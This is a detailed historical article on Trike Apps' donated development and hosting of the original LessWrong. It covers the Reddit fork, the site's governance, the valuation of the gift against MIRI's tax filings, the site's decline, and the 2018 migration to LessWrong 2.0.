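# Trike Apps' donated development and hosting of the original LessWrong

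## What Trike Apps gave, and on what terms

LessWrong is a discussion site about human rationality and artificial intelligence that opened in February 2009. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a small American charity that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, counted it among its main projects. But an Australian software firm, Trike Apps, wrote the site's software and ran its servers until a new team rebuilt the site on different code in late 2017. As far as the public documents show, Trike Apps charged nothing for this work, which was an in-kind donation (a gift of goods or services instead of money).

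LessWrong grew out of the blog Overcoming Bias. The economist Robin Hanson started the blog in November 2006, according to Issa Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community*, and its early contributors included the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who had co-founded SIAI in 2000. Yudkowsky published a long run of essays there on how people reason and where they go wrong, which readers now call the Sequences. By January 2009 the blog's writers were planning a more open sister site. Somebody had already registered lesswrong.com on 10 December 2008.

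The new site was meant to be open to more writers. In *Less Wrong: Progress Report* (April 2009), Yudkowsky admitted that the lack of automatic posting at Overcoming Bias had put off far more potential writers than he had realised. By then the new site held 113 articles and 12,428 comments. All but 13 of the articles had gone up since 5 March, when every user with more than 20 points of "karma" (the site's score for contributors) became able to post.

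SIAI's reasons for wanting such a site appear in writing only later. In its *Strategic Plan* (2011), the Singularity Institute put LessWrong's audience at over 100,000 unique visitors a month, planned to recruit supporters there, and called the community around it "a critical source of funding and talent". Its role in February 2009 is less clear. When Yudkowsky announced the test version, he mentioned plans revised in discussion with "Robin" and "Nick", presumably Hanson and Bostrom. One of the first bug reports concerned a logo on the page for the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Bostrom's research centre at Oxford. At its opening, LessWrong looks more like a joint venture of the blog's writers than a programme of one charity.

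### The firm and its founder

Wesley Moore, Trike's first developer on the project, took a job in January 2009 at the firm, then called Tricycle Developments. He spent his first weeks there turning Reddit's source code into what Moore (2009), in *My First New Site is Live*, called "a kind of community blogging platform with voting and karma". Apart from personal sites, it was the first site he had worked on from start to finish, and it was his first project in the programming language Python. He wrote that it went live on a Thursday, which could mean 26 February, when the test version opened, or a week later, when general posting began. Either way, the first build took roughly two months. Moore named no colleagues, and it is unknown how many other people at the firm worked on the site.

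Moore described the project in his post as part of his new job, so the firm presumably bore the cost of the donation by paying him while he built the site. By contrast, Python programmers among the readers later offered their own evenings and weekends.

Trike belongs to a small family of companies. *Building Value from Good Ideas*, the home page of a small investment group called Investling, lists it with Bellroy, which makes wallets, and Radiopaedia, a free radiology reference that its users write and maintain. So the group had at least one other business built on community contributions. The page advertises Trike as a developer for "difficult or complicated IT requirements" and names a partner firm, Tricycle Product Design. It doesn't list LessWrong, as one would expect, since Trike ran that site for someone else.

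Matthew Fallshaw founded Trike and co-founded Bellroy. He studied engineering, history and philosophy in Melbourne and has worked as a product designer, a factory manager and the manager of a software consultancy. He posts as matt on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do good as efficiently as possible. In his profile, he credits Trike with having "launched and hosted" the original versions of both LessWrong and the forum.

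How Fallshaw became involved in 2009 is undocumented, as is who proposed that Trike build the site. After leaving the MIRI board seat he had taken in 2014, he wrote that he had been following the field for over ten years, which may or may not reach back to the launch. His only documented office at the institute, the board seat, dates from about five years after his firm started work on LessWrong. Nothing public suggests that SIAI picked a company owned by one of its directors.

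### Turning Reddit into LessWrong

Trike built LessWrong on a fork, or modified copy, of the source code that had been published by Reddit, a site where users submit links and vote on them. BetaNews' *Reddit opens everything plus the kitchen sink to the OSS community* explained at the time that the licence let anyone modify the code if they made their changes public and acknowledged Reddit. Trike would therefore have had to publish its changes whatever the firm or SIAI preferred. Reddit did not release its protections against spam and vote cheating, so the new site started without them.

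Forking Reddit's code saved a great deal of work. It came with user accounts, threaded comments, up and down votes, several ways of sorting a discussion, and karma, a tally of the votes on a person's contributions. Yudkowsky thought the threading and sorting made for "a completely different experience of reading a post", because the best comment and the best reply to it could appear together at the top.

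Other parts had to change. Reddit was built around links to other websites, but LessWrong needed essays that people wrote and read on the site itself, so the developers added articles as a new kind of object, with an editor and a place for drafts. They also changed how posts reached the front page. Reddit used votes to decide what rose to the top, but according to the early *About* page of Less Wrong, its editors chose which posts to "promote" to the front page, and popularity was only one of their criteria.

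On 26 February 2009 visitors could register and comment, but only administrators could post. On 5 March posting opened to users above the karma threshold. By late April the developers had closed a loophole that gave people a karma point for every comment they made. Later they made a vote for an article worth ten points to its author and a vote for a comment worth one, to encourage people to write articles.

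A wiki for reference pages followed. Rice's timeline dates its creation to 12 March 2009, based on the wiki's revision history. But the April progress report still described an on-site wiki as "on the way", with a temporary one on the commercial host Wikia holding 163 articles. Most likely, the temporary wiki was created on 12 March, and its history was moved along with its contents when the permanent one opened.

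The thread *Issues, Bugs, and Requested Features*, which opened with the site, shows what the developers dealt with in the first weeks. Moore said that users had inundated it. The site's search box sent people to Trike's private test copy. Unfinished drafts turned up in lists of recent posts, or looked so much like published articles that their authors waited for replies. Essays brought over from Overcoming Bias lost their authors' names, their comments or the spaces around italics, and one gained stray Japanese characters. Users with negative karma saw an enormous positive number instead. One of them reported a score of 4,294,967,293, which is how minus three appears when a computer stores it in 32 bits and reads it back as a positive number.

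### Requests, volunteers and upkeep

After the launch, Trike Apps continued to donate hosting, system administration (the daily work of keeping servers and accounts running), and development, which included new features and repairs. The development work left the most records because Trike and Yudkowsky wanted help with it.

On 11 March 2009, two weeks after the opening, Yudkowsky (2009) asked in *Wanted* for Python programmers willing to give "a noticeable amount of time to a good cause". He called Tricycle "the main developers" and explained how they had sorted the open jobs. One label marked tasks that looked fairly easy and were open to volunteers, such as a registration page that told people what counted as a valid username. A second label, "LeaveItToUs", marked jobs that were big and complicated or on which Tricycle had strong opinions about the design. Volunteers could still attempt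 these, but the developers might have to spend time talking them through the work, so Yudkowsky asked people not to step forward unless they were fluent and serious. His example was a system of tags and "sequences" that would let a reader move through a series of essays in order. He thought importing the old posts from Overcoming Bias was best left to the site's existing designers.

Outsiders could therefore help, within limits that Trike largely set, but it was hard to do. As Yudkowsky warned in the same post, Reddit's code had no automated tests and little documentation. Would-be contributors got stuck just trying to run a copy. Trike later packaged the set-up as a virtual machine that volunteers could run at home. A group of users offered $250 for the best written introduction to the code, but nobody entered.

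No published list of priorities survives from the early years, if there was one. The launch thread included a warning to people who wanted new features that "we may not be able to implement for a while". In April 2010 Fallshaw added a note at the top of the thread, signed "matt", telling users to file requests on a public tracker at Google Code instead. Later, in *Call for volunteers*, someone with administrative rights over the tracker counted 99 open issues, many of them probably out of date, and described a "near total lack of attention". A user named Nic took on the job and had reduced the number to 52 by his next report. The hope was that Trike could keep the list in order after that.

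The later tracker separated bugs the developers had acknowledged from jobs somebody had approved for work. Trike staff asked volunteers to speak to them and to "Luke" (presumably Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the institute) before starting on either. If so, SIAI or MIRI had a say in what got built, while Trike decided how to build it and how much of its time to spend. This is an inference from a few working comments and may not hold for the whole period.

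Hosting and administration are less well documented, since people seldom write about a server that is working. The test copy's address ended in trike.com.au, which ties the firm to the servers from the beginning. Users' complaints give some idea of the rest of the work: a password reset that failed, a handful of automated accounts registering on the wiki every day, and an outage of several hours. The outage took down the wiki and Overcoming Bias but not LessWrong itself, so those two probably shared a server that the main site did not use. It is unclear whether Trike maintained that server too.

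Trike also hosted the first Effective Altruist Forum. According to the forum's repository, its code was a fork of LessWrong's, which was itself a fork of Reddit's.

### Who controlled what

No written agreement between SIAI and Trike is public, whether a contract, a letter setting out how long Trike would continue, or a statement of who would own the result. The division of control therefore has to be inferred from how the two worked in practice.

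Yudkowsky and the people around him made the editorial decisions. In the comments under the April 2009 progress report, a user called Marshall complained that Yudkowsky had told him he was not "ready" to comment and had asked others to vote him down. This is only Marshall's account, but nobody in the exchange suggested that such decisions belonged to Trike. When moderators banned users for mass downvoting in 2014 and 2015, Kaj Sotala and Nancy Lebovitz announced the bans, and neither spoke for Trike. Fallshaw's note at the head of the bug thread shows that Trike had the technical means to alter what appeared on the site, but the firm is known to have used them only for housekeeping.

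The code was public from the first weeks. The Less Wrong repository on GitHub, a service where programmers store and share code, is now under the name of Bellroy, Fallshaw's wallet company. Bellroy controls that copy and what goes into it, but not LessWrong's software more broadly, because the licence lets anyone take the code and run it. It is less clear who owned the domain name. Rice's timeline gives the date of registration but not the registrant, and no document from the early years names an owner.

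SIAI's plans for LessWrong fit this division. In its 2011 plan, SIAI proposed to keep the site active by publishing articles, use it for joint work on research problems, and produce materials for local meetups. None of the measures it listed for LessWrong dealt with software or servers.

### Payment and thanks

The closest early evidence on whether SIAI paid for part of the work is a set of notes by Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who interviewed SIAI staff about their activities and costs in February 2011. The notes put total spending at around $500,000 a year, including $226,000 for four salaries and about $15,000 a month, or $180,000 a year, for a visiting fellows programme. They don't list LessWrong's development or hosting. But the figures were rough, and the named items add up to only $406,000, so the remaining $94,000 could include a modest hosting bill. A full-time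 developer's salary is less likely to have been left out, since the staff listed the other salaries one by one.

The 2009 posts do not settle the terms either. Yudkowsky named Tricycle as the main developers but did not mention money. The clearest acknowledgement came almost four years later, in a fundraising appeal that the Singularity Institute posted on LessWrong in December 2012. In a bracketed sentence at the top, the institute said that it maintained the site "with generous help from Trike Apps" and that its salaried staff wrote much of the core content. MIRI repeated the acknowledgement in its December 2013 appeal. The word "generous" makes an ordinary commercial fee unlikely, but Trike Apps could still have charged a discounted rate, or the charity could have covered some of the costs.

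The wording also gives the institute the larger role, since SIAI "maintains" the site and Trike helps. The thanks were meant for LessWrong users to read, since the version of the 2012 appeal on MIRI's own blog opens without that sentence.

Users saw the roles the other way round. In *System Administrator Appreciation Day* (26 July 2013), John_Maxwell thanked Trike for "creating & maintaining Less Wrong" and remarked that when people on the site mentioned the firm, it was mostly to complain about bugs or ask for features. The post earned 110 points. One commenter replied that it could not be easy to adapt Reddit's code to this crowd's demands, and credited "Matt et al". Both descriptions can be true if SIAI meant the writing and the community and John_Maxwell meant the software and hosting.

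By the end, the roles were divided even more widely. The *Administration* page of the old LessWrong Wiki has a table that must date from after May 2017, because it includes lesserwrong.com, the address registered that month for the replacement site. The table lists "Trike with Mattf" under hosting and MIRI under financial support, with no explanation of what the money paid for. The "benevolent dictator and codebase owner" is a volunteer, vaniver. Another volunteer, elo, is listed as owner of the lesswrong.com domain, which may mean only that he was the person to ask about it. For the site's email and its GitHub account, whoever filled in the table entered two question marks as the owner and added the note "Trike?"

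## What the gift was worth in the public record

MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014) is the only known public document that puts a dollar figure on what was probably Trike's work. In it, Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, added up the donations MIRI received between March 2013 and February 2014. His total included $89,000 of in-kind donations from Investling, the small group whose businesses include Trike.

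Muehlhauser did not describe what Investling gave, but Trike's work is the best explanation. No other business in the group is known to have given the institute anything, and MIRI publicly thanked Trike for its help with LessWrong in December 2013, in the middle of the period. The group's other products, wallets and a radiology reference, would have been of little use to MIRI. It is less certain that the whole sum relates to LessWrong, since Trike could also have done some programming for MIRI's own website, and the same line would cover that.

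### The figure in proportion

The largest gift from a single donor in the review was $525,000 in the cryptocurrency XRP, from the developer Jed McCaleb. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, gave $250,000, and Jaan Tallinn, one of the developers of Skype, gave $100,000. Other individuals and the employers who matched their gifts gave $690,000, and small schemes such as a charity credit card brought in $5,000. Investling's in-kind gift of $89,000 was not far below Tallinn's and made up about 5.4% of the total of about $1,659,000. That percentage depends on the volatile price of XRP, and without McCaleb's gift it would be 7.8%.

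Investling's gift was also larger than MIRI's wages for non-executive staff in 2013, although the periods for the two figures overlap by only ten months. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a summary of the charity's tax returns, lists those wages as $80,257 out of $702,093 in total spending for the calendar year.

The hourly rate behind the $89,000 figure is unknown, so the amount of work is too. At an assumed $100 an hour, $89,000 would buy 890 hours, or about 17 hours a week for a year. At an assumed $50, it would buy 1,780 hours, close to a year of full-time work. Some of the total presumably reflects servers rather than anyone's time. It is also unclear who calculated the figure, and whether they used the rates Trike charged its clients or what the work cost the firm.

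The figure covers only one year and has no description attached, so it can't be used to estimate the gift's total value. LessWrong 1.0 (the version that ran on Trike's modified Reddit code) lasted almost nine years, and multiplying the figure by that time would give nearly $780,000, but the amount of work must have varied a great deal. In early 2009 Trike was building a site from scratch, and in other years it may have done little beyond keeping the servers running. The review doesn't help with other years, because MIRI left in-kind gifts out of its chart of donations from 2010 onwards.

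### How a tax return treats donated work

American charities above a certain size file a public return called Form 990 with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) every year. Donated goods count as contributions on this form, but donated services (work or the use of facilities) do not.

A schedule in MIRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2016 reconciles the revenue in its audited accounts with the revenue on the return. It lists "Donated services and use of facilities" among the amounts that belong in the accounts but not on the return. A matching line removes the same services from expenses. If MIRI's accounts showed $89,000 of free programming as both a gift received and a cost incurred, MIRI would subtract that amount from both revenue and expenses, and neither total on its return would include it.

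The accounts follow a different test, set by US accounting standards. A charity records donated work as revenue if the work creates or improves an asset such as a building, or if it takes specialised skills, comes from people who have those skills, and is something the charity would typically have had to buy otherwise. Programming and running servers clearly take specialised skills, and Trike's staff did this for a living. It is less certain that SIAI would have bought the work. If SIAI did not regard the site as its own, it might not have recorded work on it at all.

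So a charity could follow both sets of rules, record Trike's work in its accounts and still report none of it as a contribution on its return. The reconciliation should show the difference, but on the IRS's blank *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2010), a charity had to complete it only if it had audited accounts. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists audits only from 2016. For 2012 to 2015, it lists accountants' reviews, which are less thorough than audits.

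Donated work might also appear in the part of the form where a charity describes its achievements. That part must cover the charity's three largest programmes by expense, so a website that costs the charity almost nothing will rank low, however many people use it.

Two other parts of the form probably wouldn't show the gift. A charity that receives more than $25,000 in non-cash contributions must fill in Schedule M, and $89,000 is well above that. But Schedule M lists types of property, such as securities, vehicles and works of art, and programming is not property. The form also has a question about business transactions with firms that a director owns or runs. This became relevant when Fallshaw joined MIRI's board in 2014, but free work would not normally count as a business transaction.

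### The returns from 2009 to 2017

The table lists what MIRI reported in its returns for each year of LessWrong 1.0. The contribution figures come from ProPublica. The details for 2014 come from Siviq's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a page of data from that year's return, those for 2015 from Siviq's equivalent page, and those for 2016 from the return itself. A dash means that the summary data do not cover the point, though the full return for that year may.

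| Year | Reported contributions | Non-cash gifts | Donated services | LessWrong, Trike or Investling in the description of the year's work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | – | – | – | – |
| 2010 | $756,002 | – | – | – |
| 2011 | $664,211 | – | – | – |
| 2012 | $1,006,055 | – | – | – |
| 2013 | $1,329,419 | – | – | – |
| 2014 | $1,237,556 | $104,822, all securities | None reported | Not mentioned |
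| 2015 | $1,584,114 | $29,383, all securities | None reported | Not mentioned |
| 2016 | $2,277,661 | $74,954 | None reported | Not mentioned |
| 2017 | $5,846,451 | – | – | – |

The 2013 return matters most, since ten of the twelve months in Muehlhauser's review fall in that year. Its total for contributions doesn't show whether MIRI counted Investling's gift. The total is about $330,000 lower than the review's, but the review used different dates and approximate figures, and MIRI warned that the two would not match. MIRI also changed the 2013 total to $1,617,844 in its 2014 and 2015 returns, then back to $1,329,419 in its 2016 return. The difference is more than three times the size of the gift. A note in the accountants' report for 2013 would be better evidence than a comparison of these totals.

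For 2014, MIRI filled in the reconciliation even though it had no audit. The accounts showed $497,880 more revenue than the return, and according to Siviq's data, the whole difference came from a change of accounting method. Expenses were $947,787 in both. If the accounts had included Trike's free work, their expenses should have been higher than the return's. If Investling's gift was spread evenly over its twelve months, about $15,000 of it fell in January and February 2014, and that amount doesn't appear either.

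Siviq's data for 2015 include no reconciliation. MIRI's description of that year's work, reported to the tax authority, mentions *Rationality: AI to Zombies*, a book made from essays Yudkowsky had posted on Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, but does not report on the LessWrong site itself. The online forum it mentions is the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, a separate site that MIRI had launched for researchers.

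The 2016 return is the most informative because MIRI had audited accounts by then. These showed $91,555 more revenue than the return, all of it from investments that had risen in value, and expenses again matched exactly. MIRI therefore reported no donated services that year, although Trike was still hosting LessWrong. Trike's work may have become too small to record, or MIRI may have thought that it did not meet the accounting test. MIRI could also have counted the work as an ordinary contribution in both the accounts and the return, which would be contrary to the form's rules and would not show up in the reconciliation. MIRI listed $62,943 of that year's $74,954 in non-cash gifts at fair market value, and the return does not connect any of the total with Trike or Investling.

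The returns also give some evidence about whether MIRI paid Trike. For 2014 and 2015, when Fallshaw was an unpaid member of its board, MIRI answered "no" to the question about business dealings with directors' firms. The question applies only above certain thresholds, so MIRI could still have paid Trike a small amount. MIRI also reported paying no contractor more than $100,000 in 2014, 2015 or 2016. The whole organisation spent $10,912 on information technology in 2014 and $20,420 in 2015. Some payments to programmers could have been listed under other headings, such as contract services, but these figures are consistent with Trike charging MIRI little or nothing.

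### Two lists of donors

MIRI's *Top Contributors*, last updated on 30 April 2026, does not list Trike, Investling or Fallshaw. The list starts at $5,000, and a gift of $89,000 would put Investling above most of the people on it. MIRI may still have regarded the work as a donation, because the list covers only donors who wish to be recognised, and MIRI asks anyone who believes they qualify to get in touch. Fallshaw may never have asked, or may have preferred to stay off it.

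It is also unclear whether free work counts towards MIRI's list of contributors. Gifts of property seem to, since one donor's entry has the note "via Bitcoin". But Muehlhauser left in-kind gifts out of his chart of yearly donations, which used figures from MIRI's donor database. If MIRI compiles the list in a similar way, Investling would be left off whether or not it wanted to be included.

The list does include Brandon Reinhart, at $50,050. Before he first donated, he studied the charity's tax returns for 2002 to 2009 to decide whether he should. In *SIAI* (2011), Reinhart named its big donors and found that Thiel and a few others supplied most of its revenue. In 2007, for example, Thiel and two others gave a total of $323,000. Reinhart did not discuss Trike as a donor, but he warned that his figures were not exhaustive. He took most of them from reported contributions and added 2010 figures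 from the charity's donor page, and donated programming could have been missing from both sources.

The omission may have affected Reinhart's verdict as well as his list. He thought the charity had got more done in 2009 than in 2008 while spending less, and he counted the founding of LessWrong among its milestones for 2009. He gave other reasons for the improvement, chiefly a larger conference and a new programme for visiting fellows. Still, a donor who compared SIAI's output with its expenses would have credited SIAI with work that Trike's owners had funded, making SIAI look more efficient.

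### Cost, price and value

The gift's worth can mean what it cost Trike, what SIAI would have paid for the same work, or how much good the site did SIAI, and these could be very different amounts.

The gift cost Trike mainly programmers' wages and server bills, plus any paying work the firm turned down to make room. If Investling valued the gift at the rates Trike charged clients, the $89,000 figure includes a profit margin and overstates what the firm spent. If Investling counted only wages, the figure may leave out rent, equipment and lost business.

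What SIAI would have paid for the work is harder to estimate, because accepting $89,000 of free programming doesn't show that it would have spent that much. The charity spent $644,669 in 2010, according to ProPublica, so an $89,000 bill would have been about 14% of its spending that year. It could instead have put the essays on an ordinary blogging service or relied more on volunteers.

The best evidence of the site's value to SIAI is a survey in Muehlhauser's review. MIRI asked nearly everyone who had given more than $3,000 in 2013 how they first found the institute, and about 35 people answered. Twenty-one had found it through Yudkowsky's posts on Overcoming Bias or LessWrong, and another four through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long fan fiction by Yudkowsky. Each of the 21 gave over $3,000, so together they gave more than $63,000 that year, and possibly far more.

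That money can't all be credited to Trike. The survey did not separate the two sites, and Yudkowsky had been writing on Overcoming Bias for more than two years before LessWrong opened. Some of the 21 may have become readers or donors before Trike wrote any code. Others might have found the same essays wherever he published them. About half of the respondents also mentioned MIRI's new focus on technical research, which had little to do with the website, as a reason for giving.

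LessWrong did more for MIRI than introduce it to donors. MIRI found it very difficult to win donors who had not already spent a long time with the ideas and communities around effective altruism, rationality and AI risk, so it planned to send most newcomers to those communities before asking them for money. LessWrong was one of the main places they could go, so it probably also helped win some donors who had first heard of MIRI elsewhere.

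## Why the first site declined and how it was replaced

LessWrong's traffic peaked in 2012 and had fallen by about 70% by the summer of 2016. The best figures come from *LessWrong analytics (February 2009 to January 2017)*, which Issa Rice published in April 2017 using Google Analytics data supplied by Kaj Sotala, one of the moderators. Google Analytics recorded 52.2 million pageviews and 19.7 million sessions (visits to the site) in almost eight years.

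### The decline in numbers

Rice, in *LessWrong analytics post*, also released the daily counts. Adding them up gives these totals for each January and for the months when traffic turned:

| Month | Pageviews | Sessions | Pages per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2011 | 649,000 | 209,000 | 3.1 |
| January 2012 | 882,000 | 302,000 | 2.9 |
| April 2012 | 971,000 | 316,000 | 3.1 |
| January 2013 | 895,000 | 339,000 | 2.6 |
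| January 2014 | 733,000 | 256,000 | 2.9 |
| January 2015 | 652,000 | 270,000 | 2.4 |
| March 2015 | 713,000 | 291,000 | 2.4 |
| January 2016 | 412,000 | 197,000 | 2.1 |
| June 2016 | 284,000 | 142,000 | 2.0 |
| December 2016 | 386,000 | 209,000 | 1.8 |

Pageviews peaked in April 2012 and sessions in January 2013. By June 2016, pageviews were down 71% and sessions 58%. Pageviews were then at their lowest since 2009.

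Visits held up better than page views, partly because many visitors never took part in the community. The essay "How to Beat Procrastination" brought in about 274,000 visits, and 86% of those visitors left without opening a second page. People following a discussion open several pages, so the fall from three pages per visit to two suggests that the discussion shrank faster than the audience.

The counts are not exact. Google estimates large totals from samples, and one post has 681,000 pageviews but only 128,000 unique ones, perhaps because someone's browser kept reloading it. But the decline is far too large for such errors to explain. LessWrong also puts the peak in 2011–13 and the trough in 2016–17 on its history page. It lists the peak there as "over 15,000 pageviews a day", which is a big understatement, since April 2012 averaged about 32,000.

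Fewer exact figures exist for posts and comments. The team that later took over the site published *Data analysis of LW* (2019), which calls the slump "The Great Decline of 2015-2017". By its count, nobody new was commenting just before the relaunch. One long-standing user remembered having to write his own program to keep up on days with hundreds of comments.

### Testing the explanations against the dates

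Around 2013 many core members stopped posting. According to the history page, Yudkowsky could now concentrate on AI research, and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a charity that teaches reasoning skills, did most of its work offline. Other prominent writers started their own blogs, where they did not have to consider whether a subject suited LessWrong.

The best known of them was Scott Alexander, who opened Slate Star Codex on 13 February 2013, according to the *Timeline of the rationality community*. LessWrong had just had its busiest month for visits. By the following January, visits were down 24% and pageviews 18%. This timing is consistent with the new blog contributing to the decline, although LessWrong's pageviews had peaked ten months before the blog's first post. Readers also seem to have followed Alexander, since Slate Star Codex was the largest of the communities that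 had grown out of LessWrong, according to a 2016 survey.

Alexander blamed much of the decline on the loss of Yudkowsky. In a 2017 Reddit comment, he wrote that Yudkowsky could make decision theory, metaphysics and self-help feel like parts of one philosophy, but that the site felt like a random bulletin board when other people wrote about the same things. Alexander also thought that people had become too nervous to post in "Main", the section for ambitious work, and put everything in "Discussion" instead. The site then got a reputation as a place for newcomers, which kept experienced writers away.

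Some of the "Great Decline" was probably also due to readers of Yudkowsky's serial novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* leaving once they had no new chapters to discuss. He finished the novel on 14 March 2015. Based on the daily counts, pageviews reached 713,000 that month, dropped to 562,000 in April and were down to 412,000 by the next January.

The timing of the decline also fits SIAI's change of direction. In December 2012 SIAI announced that it would turn from building a movement to doing research, and the later team says that MIRI stopped maintaining the site around 2012. But in its December 2013 appeal, MIRI still described itself as maintaining LessWrong with Trike's help. It may have kept the role in name after its staff had moved on to other work.

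If abuse of the voting system began when users started complaining about it, it came too late to have started the decline. Users began to discuss mass downvoting publicly in June 2014, and moderators banned a user called Eugine_Nier for it that July. But the abuse could have made the decline worse. Eugine_Nier had apparently returned under another name by December 2014, and moderators banned a user called VoiceOfRa for similar behaviour a year later. LessWrong's traffic fell most steeply between those two dates.

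The software alone can't explain when LessWrong declined, because the site had grown on the same code, with pageviews rising by half between January 2011 and April 2012. The code better explains why nobody repaired the site once it was in trouble.

Most of these causes had little to do with Trike's donation. Trike had no say in where Alexander published or what Yudkowsky worked on. Moderation was partly an exception, because moderators decided whom to ban but relied on the software for evidence. In 2016 a user proposed a simple page where moderators could see who had downvoted a comment, and said it would be far quicker than calling technical support. If moderators had to ask the developers for that information, the software's limits helped people who abused voting.

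### An old program that few people understood

In November 2016 Anna Salamon, a co-founder of CFAR, posted *On the importance of Less Wrong, or another single conversational locus*. She argued that people working on hard problems such as AI safety needed one place where they could build on each other's arguments and assume that everyone had read the same essays. LessWrong had once been that place, and she wanted it or a successor to fill that role again. Much of the discussion under her post was about why the site was so hard to improve.

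According to the comments, a programmer would have had to work with a site that used its database mainly to run a second, handmade storage system. To run faster, the site calculated many values in advance and stored them, so a change in one place might not show up elsewhere. Vaniver, the volunteer then coordinating improvements, had seen this while helping someone test the code. He showed the tester how to give a new account some karma, but they had to wait about 15 minutes before the site registered the karma and let the account post.

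Another user, who was fluent in Python web development, had tried to add a link that would let administrators see who had voted on a comment. After four to six hours, he still did not understand the code well enough to make this small change. He expected to need another 10 to 15 hours, and gave up.

Vaniver estimated that the improvements he wanted would cost about $10,000, for 100 hours of a developer's time at $100 an hour. He said the trouble had been finding people to do the work, not finding the money. Others thought $100,000 or more was realistic, and one of them argued that a buyer who can't find anybody at his price is offering too little. Vaniver replied that he hadn't mentioned a price when looking, and he blamed where and how he had looked. But his critics had a good point about the cost of learning the code. A professional would have to spend weeks studying a program that he would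 probably never use again, and the next person hired would have to start from the beginning.

The alternative was to replace the code. Vaniver had no objection, provided the old posts and links survived. But he could make and test small repairs one at a time, while a replacement meant moving everything at once, and no existing program was clearly better. One newcomer offered to work full-time on a new version for three months without pay. Another user thought a rewrite would take him about a year and cost up to $100,000.

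*Lesswrong2* (2017), an early project description of the replacement, argues for starting again because of the old code's "age, complexity and monolithic design". "Monolithic" means that the program was one large block whose parts were hard to change separately. The description also calls the old site one of the only successful extensions of Reddit's code and says that it had been a stable platform in the community's early days.

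### Nobody clearly in charge

Besides the problems with money and programmers, nobody felt entitled both to design changes and to spend money on them, according to Vaniver. Some people felt entitled to do one or the other, but they had more important things to do. Vaniver was planning to pay a freelancer for the next large batch of changes, which suggests that by then nobody expected Trike to do that much work for free.

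The sharpest criticism of Trike's role came from a user, Alexandros, in a comment under Salamon's post. He did not know whether Yudkowsky still owned the site, who moderated it or who was working on it. He knew Trike was helping, but thought "a part-time team is only marginally better than no-team", because having no team would at least have invited somebody to step in. A site that obviously needed a new developer might have found one sooner, but it might also have gone offline. It was up to the site's owners to decide when part-time help was no longer enough.

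Oliver Habryka, who led the rebuilding, wrote in September 2017 that the main cause of the decline was that nobody had the motivation, mandate and resources to prevent it. He did not single out Trike. His example was a feature for posting links to other sites. On the old site, he said, adding it would have taken three weeks of getting permission from various people, and then a new contractor would have had to make sense of the Reddit fork. He said he could build it in an afternoon on the new code.

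In response, Salamon proposed putting one person, Vaniver, in charge as "benevolent dictator for life", a half-joking title that software projects give to a leader who has the last word. He already had administrator's powers, but she suspected that he was deferring to people who spent little time on the site. Somebody asked who could appoint him and was told that Salamon could start conversations with MIRI and with Fallshaw, "who runs Trike Apps". Fallshaw was still one of the people whose agreement mattered, more than seven years after the launch.

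The post immediately raised traffic from 9,339 pageviews on 26 November to 14,573 the next day. December's total was 31% above October's but only 40% of the peak. On 1 December Vaniver announced that downvoting was temporarily disabled. This was a crude remedy for vote abuse, but it did not require rewriting the karma system.

### Building LessWrong 2.0

Vaniver first wrote about a "Lesswrong 2.0" in 2015. By his own account in *LW 2.0 Open Beta starts 9/20* (2017), he took on organising the work although he lacked some of the core skills, and he never quite had the time to make it his top priority. Habryka joined in 2017 and did most of the work from then on, with help from Ben Pace, Raymond Arnold and others.

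The domain lesserwrong.com was registered on 30 May 2017, and on 18 June Habryka posted *Welcome to Lesswrong 2.0* there. Its outline listed a modern codebase first, then moderation, norms of discussion and new features. The team built the site on Vulcan, a forum framework in which each feature is a separate package that developers can switch on or off. The trial site ran outside Trike's hosting with a copy of the old database, so the team could experiment without affecting the live site.

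In mid-September Habryka set out his plans in detail. Any user would be able to arrange posts into a sequence, so that good writing would last instead of disappearing down a list of recent posts. He also wanted to give more weight to the votes of users whose work others had valued. The strength of a vote would depend on the base-five logarithm of the voter's karma, so a user with 625 points would have four times the voting power of a user with five. The old site had lacked adequate tools for dealing with trolls and fake accounts, so moderators would be able to cancel a user's votes, see who had upvoted a post and check which IP address an account was using.

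The trial site opened to everyone on 20 September 2017. Old users kept their accounts but needed new passwords, because the old site had stored passwords only in scrambled form and the new one scrambled them differently. Strict spam filters rejected some users' password-reset emails until Habryka corrected the site's mail settings. To attract readers, the team asked Yudkowsky to publish his new book, *Inadequate Equilibria*, on the trial site, and the first chapter appeared there on 28 October.

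### The end of Trike's hosting

The team had promised to let established users decide whether the new site should take over lesswrong.com. In March 2018 Vaniver opened the vote with *Leaving beta*, which explained why the old site could not stay as it was. The regulars agreed that it felt like an "abandoned ghost town". Newcomers who arrived through Yudkowsky's old essays would find the current discussions disappointing and leave.

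Security had also become a problem. Vaniver wrote that Trike had found it difficult to update the server and the "antiquated codebase" to handle security patches, and that the firm "would prefer to no longer be responsible for maintaining the old website". This is his account of Trike's position, in a post that argued for the move, but it is plausible because the code had come without automated tests, so an update could break something without anyone noticing at first.

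The old site stayed up through six months of public testing of its replacement, and Trike gave the new team copies of the database. The copies included private messages and email addresses, so the team did not plan to publish the full database.

The vote did not include an option to keep the old discussion site. If users rejected the new site, the likely outcome was a static archive that would preserve the essays at little cost but take no new posts or comments. Such an archive had been the main plan for LessWrong before Vaniver got involved. Some users wanted a third option, to move after the team had fixed the comment editor.

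According to the *LW migration announcement* (2018), 376 people were eligible to vote. Of these, 102 voted to move and 15 to archive the site, so 87% of the votes were for moving, on a turnout of 31%. The announcement scheduled the handover for the next day, 22 March 2018. At 6pm Pacific time, Trike would take a last snapshot of the database and give it to the new team. At 7pm, the team would change the site's domain name system entry so that lesswrong.com led to the new team's server instead of Trike's.

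Habryka reported at 7:40 on the evening of 22 March 2018 that the address had been transferred. This ended Trike's hosting of the main site, a little over nine years after the test version had opened. The import of recent posts and comments continued for some hours afterwards. Old links led to the right pages on the new site, and users kept their karma, but by the time of the vote a user had noticed that the earlier import had lost old polls and their results.

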